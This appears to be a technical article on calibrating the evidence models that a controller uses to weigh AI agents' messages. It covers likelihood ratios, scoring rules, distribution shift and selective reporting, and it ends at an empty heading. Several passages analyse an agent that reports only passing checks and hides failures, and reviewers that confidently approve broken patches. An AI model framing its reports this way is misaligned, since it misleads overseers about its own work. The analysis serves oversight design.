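# Calibration of Learned Evidence Models under Distribution Shift and Strategically Framed Messages

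## From agent messages to probabilities

Here, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task with its own instructions and tools. Many systems run several agents at once. For example, one writes code, another reviews it, and a third searches the documentation. A controller reads their messages and decides what happens next. Because agents make mistakes, it must also decide how much weight to give each message. One approach treats every message as evidence about a question that has a definite answer. The controller assigns a probability to each possible answer and revises these probabilities as messages arrive. To do this, it needs an evidence model, also called an observation model, which specifies how strongly a given message supports each answer. Engineers usually learn this model from past cases in which they know both the message and the outcome.

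The controller's probabilities are a sound basis for action only if they are calibrated, meaning that among the cases where it assigns a probability of 80%, about 80% turn out true. An evidence model that is calibrated on past cases can lose calibration in use because the tasks or the agents change. A sender may also choose its words for their effect on the reader, and mislead without stating anything false.

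Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the controller should keep probabilities over a small set of outcomes that matter for the decision. They see no need to make the language models themselves reason by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence. A language model's internal probabilities concern the next word, and these can be sharp even when it is unclear whether the code works. The controller can use its own probabilities to decide whether another agent call is worth its cost, or whether to stop or pass the case to a person. *Position* concedes that ordinary prompting does well on short, low-stakes tasks, and it presents its designs as starting points rather than a finished system.

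### A reviewer approves a program

The main example is code generation, and a simplified version is enough for most of the theory. A program either passes all its tests (Y = 1) or fails at least one (Y = 0), and the controller does not yet know which. A reviewing agent reads the program and returns the message "looks correct".

Suppose half of all such programs pass, and the reviewer approves 80% of the programs that go on to pass and 20% of those that go on to fail. Out of 200 programs, the reviewer approves 80 that pass and 20 that fail. The probability of a pass after "looks correct" is therefore 80/100, or 0.8.

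Bayes' rule in odds form reaches the same number in one multiplication:

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid z)}{P(Y=0\mid z)}=\frac{P(z\mid Y=1)}{P(z\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}$$

Here z is the message. The last fraction is the prior odds, 1 to 1 in the example, and the fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.2 = 4. Their product is odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. If the reviewer withholds approval, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and the probability falls to 0.2.

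The odds form separates the evidence from the base rate. If only one program in ten passes, the same approval with the same ratio of 4 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. The literal meaning of the message does not enter the calculation. A reviewer that approves everything has a ratio of 1, so its approvals carry no information, however sincere they sound. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, and the logarithm of the ratio is called the weight of evidence. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, trace results about this quantity to I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the 1940s.

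### Two ways to learn the ratio

When a reviewer can send only two messages, an engineer can learn the evidence model by counting how often each one is sent for good and bad programs. Real reviews are paragraphs of text and rarely repeat, so counting no longer works. Modeling p(z|y) directly would require a probability distribution over all the reviews someone might write about a good program, and another for bad programs.

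Amin (2026), in *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making*, asks language models directly for the likelihoods when screening résumés. For each of four quality levels, five models assume that the candidate belongs to that level and rate how typical the résumé is of such a candidate, from 0 to 10. The median score, divided by ten, is used as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, with an explicit prior from hiring records (65% clear rejects, 2% strong hires).

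This approach is attractive because its prior is explicit. A model that answers "is this candidate qualified?" directly uses an implicit base rate from its training text. Amin suggests this rate might be near 50%, while 5 to 10% of real applicants qualify. If the true rate is 10%, a 50% base rate would inflate the odds ninefold, and a résumé that should get a probability of 0.15 would get about 0.6.

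Such an answer can be repaired afterwards if the prior behind it is known. Amin also claims that it cannot, because dividing out the old prior recovers only ratios of likelihoods. But Bayes' rule needs only those ratios, since any common factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. In Amin's own example, a probability of 0.60 at a 50% prior implies a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying that by prior odds of 1 to 9 gives odds of 1 to 6, or a probability of 0.14. The objection holds only where the prior is unknown, which is a problem for language models because they do not report one.

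No step in the procedure checks the typicality scores against outcomes. Scores of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 2 whether such résumés are twice as common among good candidates or fifty times as common. A median score of 0 permanently rules out a quality level. Amin reports total costs 34% below those of the best single model on 1,000 résumés, but this is evidence of good decisions rather than accurate ratios, because a controller can decide well with badly wrong ratios as long as they fall on the right side of a threshold.

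The indirect route, which Papamarkou and colleagues take, starts from logged pairs of message and outcome. An engineer trains a classifier q(y|z) that reads a message and outputs a probability for each outcome. Predicting one bit from a text is much easier than modelling the text. By Bayes' rule, q(y|z) approximates p(z|y)p₀(y)/p(z), where p₀ is the base rate in the training log. Dividing by p₀(y) therefore leaves p(z|y)/p(z), and p(z) is the same for every outcome, so it drops out. The controller's update is then

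$$r_t(y)=\frac{r_{t-1}(y)\,\ell(y;z_t)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}r_{t-1}(y')\,\ell(y';z_t)^{\alpha}},\qquad \ell(y;z)=\frac{q(y\mid z)}{p_0(y)}$$

where r_t(y) is the probability of outcome y after t messages. Each agent has its own q and its own exponent α, which lets the designer shrink the effect of an unreliable source. With α = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule.

Papamarkou and colleagues use p₀ both as the controller's starting prior and as the divisor, which is correct only if the training log had that same base rate. Suppose 70% of the logged programs passed, but the rate is now 50%. The reviewer behaves as before, so 56% of the logged programs were good and approved, 6% were bad and approved, and the classifier learns q = 0.56/0.62, about 0.90. Dividing by 0.7 and 0.3 gives back the correct ratio of 4. Dividing by 0.5 and 0.5 gives a ratio of 9.3, and the controller computes a probability of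 0.90 when the correct value is 0.80. When the divisor equals the starting prior and α is 1, the first update returns the classifier's output unchanged, so it keeps the old base rate.

The classifier can take almost anything as input, including an agent's own statement of confidence. It treats "I am 92% sure" like any other message and learns from the log how much evidence that message provides.

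### What it means for a ratio to be calibrated

For probabilities the definition comes from weather forecasting. If p is the stated probability of a pass, calibration requires

$$P(Y=1\mid \text{stated probability}=p)=p$$

for every value p that the controller states. An evidence model outputs ratios, however, and these need a definition of their own. It comes from speaker recognition, where a system compares two recordings and reports how strongly they point to the same speaker. As van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, put it, "the LR of the LR is the LR". Collect all the messages to which the evidence model assigns ratio r. Such messages should be r times as common among programs that pass as among programs that fail:

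$$\frac{P(R=r\mid Y=1)}{P(R=r\mid Y=0)}=r$$

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer take the probabilities on the left side of the equation from an independent set of trials with known answers. If the evidence model supplied them, the equation would hold automatically, so checking it would not test the model.

Suppose the controller uses ratios of 4 for an approval and 1/4 for a rejection, but the reviewer approves 40% of bad programs, not the assumed 20%. An approval is then only 0.8/0.4 = 2 times as common among good programs as among bad ones. With a 50% prior, the controller assigns a probability of 0.80 after an approval, but only 67% of the approved programs pass.

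The same definition implies that calibrated ratios must average exactly 1 among programs that fail, which provides a simple check. The average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1 with the original reviewer, but 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 1.75 with the laxer one, a sign that the model overstates its evidence. An average of 1 does not prove calibration, because errors in opposite directions can offset each other.

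The two definitions are equivalent when the prior is fixed and matches the base rate. At a fixed prior, each ratio corresponds to exactly one posterior probability. With a prior of 0.5, for example, the messages with ratio 4 are the ones after which the controller states 0.8. Within any such group, the observed odds of a pass equal the observed ratio times the base-rate odds, and the stated odds equal the assigned ratio times the prior odds. If the prior matches the base rate, the stated and observed odds therefore agree exactly when the two ratios agree. Noé and colleagues set out this argument line by line. If the prior is wrong, every stated probability can be wrong even when the ratios are perfectly calibrated. The practical reason to keep the ratios is that a calibrated ratio stays usable when someone supplies a better prior.

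### Scores, and the forecaster who always states the base rate

Three measures recur in this literature. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Log loss is the average of the negative log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts into bins and averages the gap between each bin's average forecast and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

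The Brier score and log loss are proper. In the account of *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024), a work on forensic evidence, this means that forecasters do best by their own expectation when they report what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is θ and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

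$$\theta(1-p)^2+(1-\theta)p^2=(p-\theta)^2+\theta(1-\theta)$$

which is smallest at p = θ. ECE lacks this property, and the running example shows what goes wrong. Here are four ways to report on the same programs, half of which pass, with the original reviewer:

| Stated probability of a pass | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.8 after approval, 0.2 otherwise | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0 |
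| 0.95 after approval, 0.05 otherwise | 0.183 | 0.640 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 after approval, 0.01 otherwise | 0.196 | 0.929 | 0.19 |

A forecaster who ignores the reviewer and always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, since half of the programs given 0.5 do pass. It is also useless, because it assigns a likelihood ratio of 1 to every message and so never distinguishes one program from another. ECE ranks it level with the best forecaster in the table and above the overconfident one in the third row, even though the overconfident one does separate good programs from bad to some extent. Both proper scores rank the overconfident forecaster higher. Log loss also penalizes extreme claims much more than the Brier score does when they are wrong, which is why the forecaster in the fourth row does worse than the base-rate forecaster on log loss but better on the Brier score. *Evaluating Posterior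 Probabilities* (2024) concludes that calibration measures should be used only as diagnostic tools for developers, not to judge the quality of a system's probabilities. That seems right for comparing evidence models, but anyone using a controller that relies on a threshold still needs to know whether 90% of the programs it gives 0.9 pass.

Miscalibration does harm when it moves a probability across the decision threshold. Suppose shipping a failing program incurs a loss of 9 units and another round of checks a loss of 1. If the program has a 0.8 probability of being correct, the expected loss from shipping is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the controller should order the check. If the stated probability is 0.95 instead, the controller computes an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 and ships, though the true expected loss is still 1.8. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*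 (2013) constructs proper scoring rules from such decisions. It scores a forecast by the loss from the choice a loss-minimising user would make based on it, possibly averaged over several kinds of user.

### How real reviewers compare

The reviewer in the example is more reliable than agents have been in recent tests. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software changes that usually span several files. A second agent, running on the same underlying model, then inspected each finished patch and stated the probability that it was correct. Reviewers running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average probability of 73%, but only 35% of the patches worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Uncertainty Decomposition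 for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports overconfidence for GPT-5.1 on all five of its benchmarks, with ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Newer models may do better, but such percentages should be checked before anyone treats them as probabilities.

This kind of overconfidence is easy to remove with Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a smooth curve from stated to observed rates. It lowered the ECE of the GPT reviewers from 0.42 to 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues also measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen broken one, where 0.5 is guessing. The GPT reviewers scored 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.70, and a correction that keeps the order of the scores cannot raise that figure. At 0.58, a yes-or-no reviewer with the same error rate on good and bad patches would have a likelihood ratio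 of about 1.4. Its approval would raise the probability that a patch works from the base rate of 35% to about 43%. Once corrected, these reviewers are close to the first row of the table.

Telling the reviewers to look for bugs before giving a probability also lowered their confidence. GPT's confidence fell by nearly the same amount on working patches (0.11) as on broken ones (0.12), so its calibration improved but it was hardly better at telling them apart. Claude's confidence fell by 0.08 on working patches and 0.16 on broken ones. This would mean that Claude got better at telling them apart, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant with 100 tasks.

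### Calibrated for which cases?

Forensic scientists have long used likelihood ratios, and they tie every claim of calibration to a set of cases. Their usual score is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, C_llr, which is log loss in bits when both hypotheses carry equal weight. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1, and the example reviewer scores 0.72. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer fitted their corrections on 427,375 comparisons from a 2008 speaker-recognition evaluation and tested them on about ten million from 2010. The average C_llr over 25 combinations of recording length was 0.375, and the best possible correction would have scored 0.370. A fitted ratio can therefore carry over to new data with almost no loss, although in this case there were many labelled trials and the new data was similar telephone speech.

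*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), on deciding whether two texts have the same author, states that validation data should resemble the conditions of the case as closely as possible. This matters because calibration depends on the population of cases as well as on the model. Suppose half the programs in the program example are short scripts, where the reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad, and half are long programs, where it approves 70% and 30%. Half of each kind are good. Across the mixture, the reviewer approves 80% of good programs and 20% of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and a stated probability of 0.8 is exactly right. However, 90% of approved short scripts are good, compared with 70% of approved long programs. If a team fits the model on the mixture and then uses it only for long programs, the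 controller will be overconfident, though neither the reviewer nor the evidence model has changed.

That population reflects the habits of whoever writes the messages. Papamarkou and colleagues list among the limits of their proposal that agents' messages are "sometimes strategically framed", and that it may be unclear how to validate an evidence model for them or whether it can stay calibrated when conditions shift. They propose learning the model from past messages with known outcomes, recalibrating it as new outcomes arrive, and limiting how far any one source can move the probabilities. This is their reply to the possible objection that the controller only moves the hard problem of uncertainty into the evidence model. The reply is reasonable for a reviewer that is noisy but consistent, but weaker for one whose instructions begin to reward approvals, because the reviewer still writes "looks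 correct" and the controller keeps multiplying by 4 until enough of the approved programs have failed their tests.

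## What happens when the inputs change

Engineers fit an evidence model under one set of conditions, the source, and the controller uses it under conditions that may differ, the target. When they do differ, part of what the model learned usually stays correct. Which part depends on what changed, and a controller that adjusts the wrong part can make its calibration worse.

The joint probability of a message z and an outcome y splits into factors in two ways:

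$$P(y,z)=P(y)\,P(z\mid y)=P(z)\,P(y\mid z)$$

In a prior shift, P(y) changes but P(z|y) does not. Good programs become rarer or more common, but the reviewer treats good and bad programs as before. In a covariate shift, the mix of full inputs (task, code and message together) changes, but each input has the same chance of a good outcome as before. In a conditional shift, the relation between message and outcome changes, for example because the reviewer starts to approve a larger share of bad programs.

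### Fewer good programs

The example reviewer approves 80% of good programs and 20% of bad ones, and the engineers measured this when half of all programs were good. If only 20% are good now, then out of 200 programs, 40 are good and 160 are bad, and the reviewer approves 32 of each. Half of the approved programs are good, so the old posterior of 0.8 is much too high. The likelihood ratio for an approval is still 0.8/0.2 = 4, and multiplying it by the new prior odds of 1 to 4 gives the correct even odds. The posterior after a rejection also falls, from 20% to about 6%, because only 8 of the 136 rejected programs are good.

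Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, point out that under this kind of shift the share of each class that a classifier gets right does not depend on how common the class is. This has an awkward consequence for a team that monitors its reviewer by accuracy. The reviewer was right about 80% of programs before the change and is right about 80% now, since it approves 32 good programs and rejects 128 bad ones out of 200. Its accuracy has not moved, but its approval has gone from fairly good grounds for shipping to a coin toss. (With unequal success rates on good and bad programs, accuracy would move, but only between those two rates.)

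If the new base rate is known, the old posteriors are easy to convert. Zhang and colleagues multiply each one by the new base rate over the old and rescale so that the results sum to one:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid z)\propto\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,p_{\text{old}}(y\mid z)$$

After an approval, the weights are 0.8 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.32 for a good program and 0.2 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.32 for a bad one, so the probability that the program is good is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.32) = 0.5.

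When the base rate changes, the update rule must still divide by the old one. The rule of Papamarkou and colleagues uses p₀ as both starting prior and divisor, so an engineer who learns that the base rate has dropped to 20% may change it in both places. The controller then divides the classifier's old outputs after an approval, 0.8 and 0.2, by 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1 to 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is the old, wrong probability of 0.8. The new base rate has no effect because the controller both multiplies and divides by it.

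The error becomes clear when a second message arrives. If an independent reviewer with the same error rates also approves the program, the correct odds are 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, a probability of 0.8. The controller with the wrong divisor computes 1/4 × 16 × 16 = 64, a probability of 0.98. Because the divisor is a property of the classifier, it should keep its value from the training log until someone retrains the classifier. Only the starting belief should change with the base rate.

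All of this assumes that good programs in the new conditions resemble the old good ones, and that bad programs resemble the old bad ones. That is plausible for one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hospital in another region where the same diseases occur at different frequencies. It is less plausible for code. If fewer programs pass because the tasks have become harder, the programs are probably harder to review too.

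### More long programs

For the short scripts of the previous section (approval rates of 90% and 10%), an approval has a likelihood ratio of 9, and for the long programs (70% and 30%) it has a ratio of 2.33. The ratio of 4 for an even mix is not the average of the two, because it is the approval rates that average out and not their ratios. If long programs make up a share h of both the good and the bad programs, an approval has the ratio

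$$\mathrm{LR}(h)=\frac{0.9-0.2h}{0.1+0.2h}$$

The likelihood ratio of an approval falls to 2.85 when 80% of programs are long and to 2.33 when all of them are. If half the programs are good, an approved program passes with probability 0.74 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, but the controller's estimate stays at 0.8.

Let x be the kind of program. The chance of a pass given only the message is an average over kinds:

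$$P(Y=1\mid z)=\sum_x P(Y=1\mid x,z)\,P(x\mid z)$$

For an approval, the first factor is 0.9 for short scripts and 0.7 for long programs regardless of the task mix, but the second factor depends on the mix. An evidence model that receives both the length and the message learns the first factor, so its probabilities stay right when the mix changes. For that model, the change is a covariate shift. A model that receives only the message learns the whole sum under the old mix. When the mix changes, the relation between its input and the outcome changes too, so for this model the change is a conditional shift. Whether a new task mix makes the probabilities wrong therefore depends partly on which inputs the engineers gave the model.

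Papamarkou and colleagues do not claim that a message contains everything relevant to the outcome. They suggest checking on held-out tasks whether richer features would substantially change the predictions. The check works in the example because adding length as a feature changes a prediction of 0.8 to 0.9 or 0.7. It would find nothing if the held-out tasks were all short scripts.

Correcting for a change in the base rate can make a correct probability wrong. Suppose 70% of short scripts are good but only 30% of long programs are, and approval multiplies the odds that a program is good by 7/3. An approved long program then has odds of 3/7 × 7/3 = 1, or a probability of 0.5, and a model that takes length into account outputs 0.5. Now the share of long programs rises from half to 80%, which lowers the overall base rate from 50% to 38%. An approved long program is still good half the time, but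 a controller that detected the lower base rate and applied the prior-shift formula would reduce the model's probability to 0.38. The formula is exact when only the base rate has changed, but wrong when the base rate fell because of something the model already takes into account.

Real reviewers respond to difficulty, though less symmetrically than the example reviewer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had fifteen language models check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The checkers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. Part of the reason is that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare, so they reject a correct answer when their own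 solution is wrong. In the hard set, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

This pattern weakens rejections more than approvals. Suppose the reviewer approves 20% of bad programs of either length, but 90% of good short programs and 70% of good long ones. The likelihood ratio of good to bad after an approval is 4.5 for short programs and 3.5 for long ones. After a rejection, it is 0.1/0.8 = 1/8 for short programs and 0.3/0.8 = 3/8 for long ones, so rejecting a long program is three times weaker as evidence. A team concerned only with bad programs being approved would not notice, because that rate is 20% for both lengths.

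On the hard reasoning problems, the checkers did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues averaged the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, and the result was below one half. The checkers therefore approved wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, which means the likelihood ratio of an approval was below 1. A controller that multiplies its odds by 4 after an approval would then raise its probability when it should lower it.

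### A new author or a new reviewer

A reviewer's approval also depends on which model wrote the work. On the mathematics problems of Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Difficulty does not explain the gap, since the comparison uses only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Strong models' mistakes are harder to notice because these models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument, whereas weak models contradict themselves.

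The checker approved 32% of the weak model's wrong answers and 83% of the strong model's. Even if it accepted every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of an approval would be at most 1/0.32, about 3.1, for the weak model and 1/0.83, about 1.2, for the strong one. A team that upgrades its coding agent but keeps the same reviewer should therefore expect more good programs but much less informative approvals. The models in this experiment are old, and the size of the effect may differ for current ones. But the trend also held for reasoning models and for a checker with 235 billion parameters, so it is probably not limited to small models.

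The reviewer can change when a vendor replaces the underlying model or an engineer edits the prompt. Suppose the new version approves 95% of good programs and 60% of bad ones. An approval now has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60 = 1.58. If half the programs are good, 61% of approved programs pass, but the controller still gives them a probability of 80%. A rejection becomes stronger evidence, because this more lenient reviewer rarely rejects good programs. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.40 = 1/8, so a rejected program passes 11% of the time, while the controller still gives it a probability of 20%.

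Because approvals and rejections move in opposite directions, no single adjustment to the reviewer's weight repairs both. Bahi (2026) shows in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* that a single adjustment can be enough for a simple class of networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. After a shift, the true log odds can equal the model's log odds t multiplied by a single factor κ. The model then outputs σ(t), where σ converts log odds to a probability, but the true probability is σ(κt). If κ is below 1, the model is overconfident, and multiplying its log odds by κ restores calibration.

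The change from the even mix to only long programs has this form, with κ = ln 2.33/ln 4 = 0.61 for both approvals and rejections. The lenient reviewer would need κ = 0.33 for approvals and κ = 1.5 for rejections. A controller that gave less weight to both of this reviewer's verdicts would be better calibrated on approvals but worse on rejections.

If the controller sees only the messages, the lenient reviewer also looks like a change in the programs. Approvals rise from 50% of all reviews to 77.5%. Under the old approval rates, a share π of good programs produces approvals at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6π. A controller that assumed a pure prior shift would solve for π and conclude that 96% of programs are now good. It would then give an approved program a 0.99 probability of being good, when the true figure is 0.61. Only test results can show which explanation is correct. The problem is harder if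 the sender has learned which messages influence the controller.

Kaddour and colleagues changed only the prompt for their patch reviewers. With the standard prompt, 72% of the reviewers' statements about failing patches gave a chance of success of 0.7 or more. When the prompt told reviewers to look for bugs, the share fell to 45%. If a controller counts a statement of 0.7 or more as an approval, the likelihood ratio of an approval is at most 1/0.72, or 1.4, under the standard prompt and 1/0.45, or 2.2, under the bug-hunting one. The ratios reach these limits only if every working patch was approved. For one failing patch, a one-line fix, the standard reviewer gave an 85% chance of being correct because the fix looked like the code around it. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that a later step would drop the new field from the output.

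Confidence estimates also depend on when they are requested. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates while the work was still in progress. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Reviewers running on the same model gave an average of 61% once the patches were finished. All these figures are for the same set of tasks, 27% of which succeeded. Confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so the drop did little to distinguish them. An evidence model fitted on reviews of finished patches would treat a 17% estimate as strong evidence of failure, even though the low figure mostly reflects when the estimate was requested.

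In a smaller test on 25 patches, reviewers running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave their own model's patches an average of 74% and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%. Kaddour and colleagues describe this as a preference for the model's own work. But Gemini reviewers also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and Gemini's own 72%. The gap was about 20 points for both reviewers, and GPT's patches did succeed more often in the main experiment, so a difference between the two models' patches explains the ratings at least as well as favoritism does. Under either explanation, a reviewer's estimate of 75% means something different depending on which model wrote the patch.

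A correction fitted to one model should be checked before it is used on another. The GPT reviewers barely separated working patches from broken ones, so the curve that corrects their estimates must be nearly flat, giving most patches a probability close to GPT's success rate of 35%. Applied to Gemini reviewers judging Gemini patches, that curve would give probabilities of roughly 35% or more, although only 22% of the patches worked. Kaddour and colleagues tested only coding tasks, where passing tests define success, and they expect that overconfidence may look different where success is a matter of judgment. Their results are good evidence that stated confidence depends on the model, the prompt and when the model is asked, but they do not show how far off a correction learned on code would be for, say, legal research.

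### Inputs unlike any in the training data

A covariate shift is harmless only if the model has learned the true chance of each outcome for every input it will receive. At best, a fitted model has learned this for inputs like those in its training data. To test models on other inputs, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers on clean pictures and then distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They classed this as covariate shift because the distortions change the picture but not its correct label.

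One of the remedies they compared was temperature scaling, which divides the network's log odds by a single number fitted on clean pictures. Another was an ensemble, the average of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the ECE on distorted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Position among the distorted test sets, by ECE | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
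|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| 75th percentile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling does best where errors are small and falls behind the ensemble where they are large. It was never worse than no correction on these images, but it was on ad-click data, where Ovadia and colleagues simulated change by randomly replacing categories with unfamiliar ones. The median ECE on that data was 0.097 for the plain network and 0.113 after temperature scaling. The ensemble's was 0.100, also no better than the plain network's, although its Brier score was better. A correction fitted on the source contains no information about the target, so it can help only to the extent that the model happens to err in the same way on both.

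The networks were also often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Most methods trained on handwritten digits made confident predictions on images from a dataset that contained no digits. A text classifier trained on posts from ten newsgroups was tested on posts from ten others, none of which fitted any of its categories. Of the methods tested, only the ensemble became consistently less certain. These were small networks, and the numbers are now of historical interest. The problem remains, because a classifier's probabilities must add up to one even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

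An evidence model assigns a likelihood ratio even to a message unlike any in its log. Suppose a classifier has learned that each phrase of praise in a review doubles the odds of a pass, from a log in which no review had more than two such phrases. The highest ratio the log supports is 4. If a new reviewer writes eight phrases of praise about every program, the classifier computes a ratio of 2⁸ = 256 and, from a 50% prior, a 0.996 probability of a pass. No data supports the assumption that the eighth phrase counts for as much as the first, and a different classifier that fits the same log equally well could level off at 4. A refusal, an error trace or a review in another language raises the same problem. Papamarkou and colleagues list reliable uncertainty estimates for agent messages under distribution shift as an open research problem.

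The next table shows how each change affects the controller's probability after an approval. Half of the programs of each kind are good, except in the rows where the base rate changes.

| Change | What stays valid | What breaks | Stated | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift: only 20% of programs are good | Approval rates for good and bad programs; the ratio of 4 | The old prior and all old posteriors | 0.80 | 0.50 |
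| Only long programs; the model receives length and message (covariate shift) | The posterior for each length and message | Averages over the old mix | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only long programs; the model receives the message alone (conditional shift) | Approval rates within each kind of program | The pooled ratio of 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Stronger author, same reviewer (conditional shift with a new base rate) | Roughly, the approval rate for good work | The approval rate for bad work; the old prior | 0.80 | Depends on both changes |
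| More lenient reviewer (conditional shift) | The base rate | The ratios for approvals and rejections | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Message unlike any in the log | The probability held before the message | The fitted ratio, now an extrapolation | Any value | Unknown |

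## How selection and wording change what a true message proves

A message can mislead a controller even when every sentence is true, because the sender chooses which true sentences to send. Suppose a coding agent runs three checks on each program it writes. Good programs pass each check 90% of the time and bad programs 50% of the time, and for either kind of program the three results are independent. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a failure has one of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The agent reports "checks 1 and 2 passed" and does not mention check 3.

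A controller that counts two passes multiplies 1.8 by 1.8 and gets 3.24, which turns even odds into a probability of 0.76 that the program is good. This is correct if the agent chose to report checks 1 and 2 before it saw any results. But if the agent always lists every pass and leaves out every failure, it omits check 3 only when that check has failed. The correct ratio is then 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.65, which gives a probability of 0.39, so the message is evidence against the program even though both passes are real.

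The evidence is the fact that this sender chose to send this message, so the likelihood has to include the rule by which it chooses. Let U be the event that the content of message z is true. A truthful sender sends z only when U holds, and the likelihood ratio therefore splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(z\mid Y=1)}{P(z\mid Y=0)}=\frac{P(U\mid Y=1)}{P(U\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P(z\mid U,Y=1)}{P(z\mid U,Y=0)}$$

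The factor that contains only U is the ratio for the content, 3.24 in the example. The other is a selection factor. It compares how often the agent sends the message about good and bad programs when its content is true. If checks 1 and 2 have passed, an agent that hides failures sends this message only when check 3 fails, which happens for 10% of good programs and 50% of bad ones. Its selection factor is 0.2. The same words have other ratios under other rules:

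| How the agent chooses what to report | Selection factor | Likelihood ratio of "checks 1 and 2 passed" | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks two checks at random and reports both results | 1 | 3.24 | 0.76 |
| Reports two passes whenever at least two checks passed | 0.6 | 1.94 | 0.66 |
| Reports every pass and omits every failure | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

A single pass raises the same problem. If the agent picks one check at random and finds that it passed, the ratio is 1.8. If it looks at all three results and names one that passed whenever it can, it will name one for 99.9% of good programs and 87.5% of bad ones, so the ratio is only 1.14. "Check 2 passed" is then no stronger evidence than "at least one check passed". Running more checks makes such reports even weaker. With ten checks, almost all good programs and 98.9% of bad ones pass at least two, so if the agent shows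 two passes whenever it can, the ratio is 1.01.

If failures are never reported, a controller that multiplies the ratios of reported results can only raise its probability. For the agent that hides failures, this controller's ratios average 2.74 over bad programs, whereas calibrated ratios would average 1. Giving the agent less weight, by raising its ratios to a smaller positive power, does not correct the error in the two-pass message. The ratio for that message is 3.24, which stays above 1 when raised to any positive power, and the correct ratio is below 1.

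### The Monty Hall problem

The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows a goat. He never opens the contestant's door or the door with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, and he opens door 3 half the time if he has no preference. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so door 2 has a probability of 2/3. If he had chosen between doors 2 and 3 without knowing where the car was, and door 3 happened to hide a goat, doors 1 and 2 would be equally likely.

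Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, trace such puzzles to conditioning in the wrong space. The contestant who answers "one half" uses a naive space, which lists only where the car might be. The correct calculation needs a sophisticated space, which also lists what the host would do in each case. This larger space is often hard to specify. If the host opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1, then after he opens it, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The space is even harder to specify for a language model's reviews, because nobody can list every paragraph the model might have written.

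### When the selection rule does not matter

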